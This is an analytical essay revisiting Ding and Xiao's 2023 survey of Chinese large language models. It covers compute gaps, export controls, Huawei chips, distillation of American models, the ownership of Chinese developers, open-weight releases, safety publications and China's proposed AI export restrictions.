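The evidence also supports Ding and Xiao's finding about shortages. PanGu-α used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and PLUG about an eighth. Even if Alibaba had trained PLUG for all 120 days at the same rate, it would have used only 40 percent as much compute as GPT-3. Neither case is conclusive, because developers can cut a run short for other reasons, such as disappointing results. GLM-130B, which Ding and Xiao don't use, is clearer evidence. Zeng and colleagues had the cluster for 60 days and trained on as many tokens as they could in that time. They also sized the model to run on a single server with eight A100s.

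American export controls cannot explain most of this, because 22 of the 26 models were already out when the US restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022. An earlier measure had barred Huawei from having its chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which may have affected PanGu-α. But a more likely cause is money, since Ding thought commercial targets held Chinese laboratories back.

Nvidia's dominance is the best supported of Ding and Xiao's findings on computing power. Their table and text identify the chips used for 20 of the 26 models, and 17 of those 20 used Nvidia chips at least in part. Of the other three, PanGu-α and Zidong Taichu, a Chinese Academy of Sciences model for text, images and sound, were trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. The third, BaGuaLu, ran on a Sunway supercomputer whose 14-nanometre processors Ding and Xiao called "rather dated". Titan counts among the 17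 because Baidu used both its own Nvidia V100s and Ascend chips at the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Lab.

### More from fewer chips

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of later models. It rates its confidence in each estimate, because most companies publish too little for an exact calculation.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
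| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |

DeepSeek-V3 used at least ten times as much compute as Yuan 1.0 but only a sixth as much as GPT-4. Its March 2025 update still scored higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 136.5 to 125.8.

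Its design explains much of the saving. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If DeepSeek's model had used every parameter for every token, training would have taken 18 times as much computation. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which lets a chip do more operations a second and move less data. The model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, compresses its stored working data to save memory when the model is running.

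DeepSeek still depended on American hardware. It trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the October 2022 export controls. The H800 had slower links to other chips than the version sold elsewhere, so DeepSeek's engineers had the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4 exaggerates China's efficiency, because everyone's methods improved in the 21 months between them. Two open-weight models from the summer of 2025 are a fairer comparison. Alibaba's July version of Qwen3-235B used an estimated 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 145.3 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 4.9 × 10²⁴ and scored 139.6. The ranges of the two scores overlap, and gpt-oss-120b was far from OpenAI's best model, but Alibaba does seem to have got better performance from about the same amount of training compute.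 However, if Alibaba trained its model on answers from another company's model, the estimate would leave out the compute used to train that other model.

These estimates also exclude the experiments that come before a final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used much more compute on experiments than on final runs. A laboratory therefore needs more chips to develop an efficient model than to do the final training run alone.

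### Does a shortage of chips hold China back?

Epoch AI thinks that having less computing power holds Chinese laboratories back. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. A poorer laboratory might compensate by inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods or training on the answers of their models. But these help it catch up only if they benefit it more than they benefit richer laboratories, which can run more experiments and can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can read theirs. Epoch AI concludes that only training on rivals' answers clearly favours the poorer side, and guesses that this shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it.

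Spending plans suggest that the difference will last. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Part of this gap comes from differences in capital rather than in access to chips, so export controls do not explain all of it.

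Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large amounts of compute harder to get, but have also pushed China to build a chip industry that may not need American technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues more firmly for keeping the controls. It estimates that if the US exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

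Compute clearly matters, but the size of the compute gap does not directly determine how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The strongest evidence is that the lag shrank from years to months while the compute gap stayed wide. If two speculative estimates are right, Grok 4 used about 33 times as much training compute as Qwen3-Max, yet it scored only two points higher on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size, though, and GPT-5 used only about four times as much compute as Qwen3-Max.

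### How far Huawei has replaced Nvidia

Domestic chips made up 41 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2025, and about half of those were Huawei's, according to data from the research firm IDC that Chan cites. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90 percent or more of the market. This shift overstates China's independence from American technology. Export controls limit what Nvidia can sell in China, so Huawei's share could rise even if its output did not. The 2025 figure also combines chips for training models with chips for running them, and it leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

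Huawei's output is still small beside Nvidia's. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's usable supply to be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, these figures give a gap in total computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Chinese chip factories also lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, so they must make repeated passes on older equipment, which raises costs and spoils more chips.

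Even so, China has enough domestic chips to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Running at 30 percent of peak speed, they could in theory train DeepSeek-V3 in under two days and Grok 4 in about eight months.

In practice, software is a serious obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Baidu had a similar problem when training Titan in 2021. Ascend chips were slow on the model's small layers, but after engineers redistributed the work, training ran about twice as fast with only 22 percent more chips.

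The best-known claim to have trained a very large model on domestic hardware comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, but leaves open whether this is technically plausible. The accelerators may not be Huawei's. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips already run popular models but are only beginning to be used for training. It is unclear how much of the training for the other leading Chinese models of 2026 was done on Huawei's chips, but Moonshot, at least, still depends heavily on computing power abroad.

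### American models as teachers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Baidu distilled its own model, Titan, into several smaller ones, partly to save energy. The dispute is over Chinese developers who distill American models.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation, published on 17 November, that examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material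 in other languages. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

These documents are good evidence that distillation is common, but weaker evidence about flagship models, because the examples mostly concern small models or narrow skills. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. That is less than one percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, though worked answers to hard problems can improve a model far more per token than ordinary web pages.

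A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Chan also thinks distillation cannot fully explain China's progress, and points to published innovations that American researchers recognise. Zhipu has adopted one of these, DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts.

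The size of the gap doesn't show how much Chinese laboratories depend on American models. If Chinese models stay seven months behind, their developers might be making their own advances as fast as American laboratories, despite the export controls. It's also possible that the controls are holding them back badly, but they keep pace by copying methods from each new American model and learning from its answers. If American companies cut off access to their models, only the progress that relies on those models would stop. A small gap also doesn't show that the controls have failed, since nobody knows how small it would have been without them.

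The effects of a change in access would be more informative, and access began to change in late 2026. On 26 November The Business Times carried another Reuters report that Zhipu had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. One anonymous source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, Zhipu's flagship depended significantly on American models.

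A US rule that took effect on 19 November also requires licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule was only a week old, so it can hardly have caused the delay, but the same source said it could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot's forecast of slower releases also assumes it will lose that access. Because the rule and the safeguards are tightening at the same time, it will be hard to tell which caused any later slowdown.

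## Who builds the models, who can use them and what is said about their risks

State-sponsored laboratories supplied some of the computing power for the early Chinese models, and Ding and Xiao's 2023 report treats these laboratories as central. Private companies have since taken the lead, and many now let anyone download their models instead of screening applicants. Some Chinese developers also publish safety tests, but the binding rules mostly concern content.

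### Three state-sponsored laboratories

The Chinese government had usually funded research through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. For large models, Ding and Xiao described three laboratories that instead pooled money, researchers and computers from government, universities and companies, and often built the models themselves. Ding and Xiao thought this "big science" approach might suit models that cost so much to train.

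BAAI, the most prominent of the three, is a nonprofit founded in 2018 and sponsored by the Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's city government and party committee. It brought together scholars from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and senior figures from companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. Ding and Xiao considered it China's most ambitious project aimed explicitly at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

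Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, which the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba created together, helped to build BaGuaLu. Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen provided computing power for ERNIE 3.0 Titan and was one of Huawei's partners on PanGu-α.

Ding and Xiao's own table suggests that companies mattered at least as much as the three laboratories. It lists at least one of the laboratories as a developer of 11 of the 26 models, and at least one company as a developer of 16. The table may undercount BAAI's models, because it doesn't list BAAI as a developer of two that belonged to its WuDao series.

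In April 2022, plagiarism was found in more than ten sections of *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a 200-page BAAI literature review with nearly a hundred authors. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had passed the work to graduate students, giving them as little as a week to write a section. Ding and Xiao took this as a sign that BAAI might struggle to coordinate so many people and check their work. It is weaker evidence about BAAI's models, because some of them came from small teams. The paper on its video generator CogVideo, for example, has five authors.

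### Does the state drive Chinese AI?

In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) argues that sustained state support underpins China's open models. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered cloud companies up to half off their power bills, and the government subsidises the use of models. Luong also reports that the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the number of American ones rose from 213 to 622.

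These counts don't show that state support caused the growth. ChatGPT and Meta's downloadable Llama models appeared in the same period, and both gave Chinese companies reasons to build their own models. The United States also added more open models than China, 409 against 305. Data centres in the regions with cheap power were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

Qian reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *China's AI Landscape*, based on more than 6,000 official records. Since 2023, developers have had to file AI models with Chinese regulators before offering them to the public. Qian found that private companies had dominated both development and deployment since then. State bodies mostly built specialised tools, such as Tongji University's model for civil engineers. China Mobile had three models on the register, China Telecom five and Inspur seven. Qian counts Inspur, the maker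 of Yuan 1.0, as state-owned.

The register is a poor guide to a model's importance, though. All of DeepSeek's versions share one entry, and military and internal company systems are not listed. Local governments also pay for filings, which probably inflates the number of entries. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan (about $7.1 million) for foundation models trained on at least ten billion tokens. That threshold is low, since Huawei trained PanGu-α on four times as many tokens and DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 1,500 times as many.

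The ownership of the leading companies is better evidence. According to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, High-Flyer, and seems to have had little or no direct state support. China's premier invited DeepSeek's founder to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted attention. Alibaba is publicly traded, and Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu is a partial exception, because it came out of Tsinghua University and has both state and private investors.

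The state still helped all of them indirectly. Meinhardt and colleagues credit public education and research funding with producing the engineers who build these models. The state did not single out DeepSeek for support early on, but once the company succeeded, the state began to supervise it more closely and treat it as a national asset. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, cite reports that provincial authorities screen DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its staff have surrendered their passports.

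### Where the teams of 2022 went

Zhipu has the clearest link to the report's sample. It built GLM-130B with Tsinghua and BAAI, and has kept the GLM name. BAAI therefore helped start one of today's leading series, although it is now less prominent itself. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 open language models, lists 13 Chinese developers, but none of Ding and Xiao's three laboratories. One of the 13, InternLM, comes from another public institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

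Alibaba's M6 models probably led to Qwen, as the two projects seem to share researchers. J. Lin and A. Yang were first authors on the M6 papers. Justin Lin was Qwen's technical lead in January 2026, and someone named Yang was first author on the 2025 Qwen3 paper. Both surnames are common, but two matches within one company are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Moonshot is linked to the report's sample through its founder, Yang Zhilin, who earlier co-founded Recurrent AI, one of Huawei's partners on PanGu-α. That doesn't show that Moonshot's Kimi inherited anything from PanGu-α. Meituan, which later released its own large models, appears in the sample only as co-developer of the tiny ConSERT.

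High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in July 2023, three months after the report came out. MiniMax, which former engineers from the surveillance company SenseTime had started in 2021, had no model in the sample. A survey of the largest published models could hardly have picked out either company. The report did include models from Zhipu and Alibaba, but they didn't stand out from Inspur's or Baidu's in size or benchmark scores.

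### From application forms to downloads

In January 2023 Ding and Xiao applied to use Yuan 1.0, GLM-130B, BAAI's WuDao platform and Baidu's Wenxin platform. They called these the only four publicly accessible models, although the two platforms each offered several. Applicants for Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B had to describe their backgrounds and intended uses, but applicants for the two platforms did not. Ding and Xiao thought developers restricted access mainly to prevent misuse.

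The count of four is too low if it is meant to include downloadable models, because Ding and Xiao's table also lists CogVideo and the image generator Taiyi as open-source.

Developers can't do this kind of screening once they release a model's weights, because they can't control who uses a copy or what for. Licences have also loosened. In 2024 Alibaba limited two sizes of Qwen2.5 to research, but it released Qwen3 under a licence that permits almost any use, as DeepSeek did with R1. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, only very large commercial users have to credit the model. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had praised closed models, released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

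Lambert and Brand found that by August 2025, Chinese open models had passed American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. But Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. All the other Chinese models together had about 208 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama.

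Downloads are also a rough measure of use. Every request for a model's files counts, including those from automated software tests, but a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads. When Lambert and Brand adjusted for model size, two large American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had roughly 17 to 20 times the expected number of downloads, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had fewer than expected.

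Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models, give a closer measure of actual use. Among the most-used open models there, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. However, closed models still accounted for roughly 70 percent of the site's total, according to Liu in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

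Xiao, by then a partner at the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, told Liu that Chinese developers had to release their models openly because Chinese consumers and companies don't pay for software. This explains why developers can't charge much, but not why they release the weights, since they could offer free chatbots without doing so. Alibaba has another motive, because it rents out computers on which customers run Qwen, and start-ups use open models to attract developers. An analyst also told Liu that if the US imposed sanctions on a Chinese company, other people could keep using products based on its open models.

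### Spreading a technology and inventing it

Ding has long argued that a country gains more from spreading a technology through its economy than from inventing it. In the late 19th century, the United States produced few major inventions but was very good at applying European advances in industry, in fields such as chemical engineering. The Soviet Union had many great scientists but struggled to get their work into its factories.

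In 2023 Ding expected China to have trouble adopting AI widely. The country scored very well on its top companies' research spending, but only moderately on how widely businesses adopted information technology. About 100 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 400 American ones. China had adopted mobile payments quickly, but Ding thought this was a special case because credit cards had never become common there and a payment app doesn't need skilled engineers in every company that uses it.

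At the time, Ding also said that Chinese companies lacked the open-source methods that help a technology spread. Open-weight models have removed that obstacle, because a company can now adapt a strong model without training its own or paying for each request. By March 2025, at least 72 Chinese local governments had installed DeepSeek's models.

Installing a model does not necessarily make an organization more productive. In Qian's data, state bodies used AI mainly for narrow jobs such as answering bank customers' questions. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut the repair rate by 20 percent and saved over a million yuan a year, about $140,000. That saving is useful for one factory, but it is weak evidence about the whole economy.

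Anyone can use open weights, and American companies such as Airbnb use Qwen, which is another reason to doubt that downloads of Chinese models show China is winning on Ding's terms. If spreading a technology matters most, free models help whichever country is best at using them, and on Ding's 2023 indicators that was the United States.

Luong expects China to benefit more, because its factories will produce data that developers can use to improve their models. That is plausible for robots and industrial inspection, but Zhipu's Tang Jie wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were still "fragmented and scattered".

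### What a count of ethics discussions can show

Twelve of the 26 papers or announcements in Ding and Xiao's sample discussed ethics or governance, mostly bias, misuse or environmental harm. This refuted the common Western belief that Chinese developers never discussed such things. But Ding and Xiao did not count how many comparable Western papers did, and they warned against taking these discussions at face value.

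Several papers presented more efficient training as a way to reduce emissions, but this is weak evidence of environmental concern, since Baidu and Alibaba would have wanted to save computing power anyway. Alibaba's developers went further in their paper on M6-10T. They had tried to remove hate speech, terrorism and pornography from the training data, admitted that some would remain, and recommended restricting access to models not trained on common public datasets.

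In the most revealing example, from the Yuan 1.0 paper, the model was given a prompt with opinions about the survival of patriarchy and wrote that women's fertility was the basis of their social status. The developers explained that people can easily steer even an unbiased model, because it learns to continue in the user's style. They deserve credit for publishing the example, but their explanation doesn't solve the problem. Training on human feedback, which Ding had not found in any of the 26 projects, is one way to make a model less likely to follow such a prompt.

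Ding thought that Chinese concern about bias came largely from Western organisations, while concern about privacy came from the Chinese public's own complaints. He found less discussion of AGI and long-term safety in China than in the West. Exceptions included Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, who argued that researchers should not even touch "strong AI".

### Safety tests, commitments and rules

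By 2025 some Chinese developers were publishing safety tests, not just discussing risks. Meinhardt and colleagues' brief profiles four model families. DeepSeek published a 12-page safety report on R1 months after releasing the model, and Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety evaluations. The brief mentions no such material for Qwen3 or GLM-4.5. Two of four hand-picked families is no better a sample than 12 of 26 papers, but published tests give outsiders something to check.

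Around the time of R1's release, 16 Chinese companies also announced safety commitments similar to those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul in May 2024. A few weeks later, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The commitments are voluntary, and Singer and Sheehan suspect that closer attention from the Communist Party may make companies less willing to set their own safety policies.

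Singer and Sheehan trace China's binding rules instead to the Communist Party's wish to control information. In April 2023 regulators proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and output, which was effectively impossible. Ding predicted in June that regulators would soften the draft, and they did in July. Since September 2025, further rules have required providers to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

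Ding was less accurate in predicting that the burden of censorship would push Chinese companies away from public chatbots and towards business software. The number of generative AI services filed with the national internet regulator rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may worry less about a chatbot because it answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer does not spread like a viral post.

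The filing system covers services offered to the public in China, not what Chinese companies do abroad. It also cannot control people in other countries who download a model and run it privately. For those users, the developer's own safety work matters more than China's rules. Luong cites a NIST finding that DeepSeek's open models were more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones.

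### National pride and the fear of a blockade

Ding and Xiao used "technonationalism" for talk that ties technical achievement to national strength, and found three forms of it, one of which was a preference for domestic technology. Huawei stressed that it had trained PanGu-α entirely on Chinese hardware and software, and Baidu advertised its use of Huawei's chips for Titan, though it had also used Nvidia's. But in a 2021 survey of people working on computer vision, only about 3 percent said they would use Chinese programming frameworks rather than American ones.

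The second form was fear of losing access to Western models. OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 in China, and an expert at BAAI warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". He compared the development of large models to an arms race and said BAAI had a duty to release its own. The third form was pride in records. For example, BAAI's developers presented WuDao 2.0 as better than its Western rivals at their 2021 conference.

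Ding and Xiao called this kind of talk "quite prevalent", but they gave examples rather than a count. Some of the examples are weak, because Western developers also compare their models with rivals, and Huawei had an obvious commercial reason to praise its own chips.

In October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of AI technology. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt.

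The draft would ban some exports, including AI that writes and alters malicious code, and require a licence for others, such as AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the aims included preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, has a more nationalist tone. Its experts say China used to rely on imported technology and now exports it as well, and one wants to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's best work.

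The proposal partly reverses the fear of 2021, since China would now be the one withholding technology. Companies would need permission to install restricted Chinese models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, which is the kind of access the BAAI expert was worried about.

Developers would also need a licence to release restricted technology openly, but the ministry promises to grant it almost automatically. This would burden them little at first, though it could give officials notice of each release and a way to block one later. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about going further and limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.
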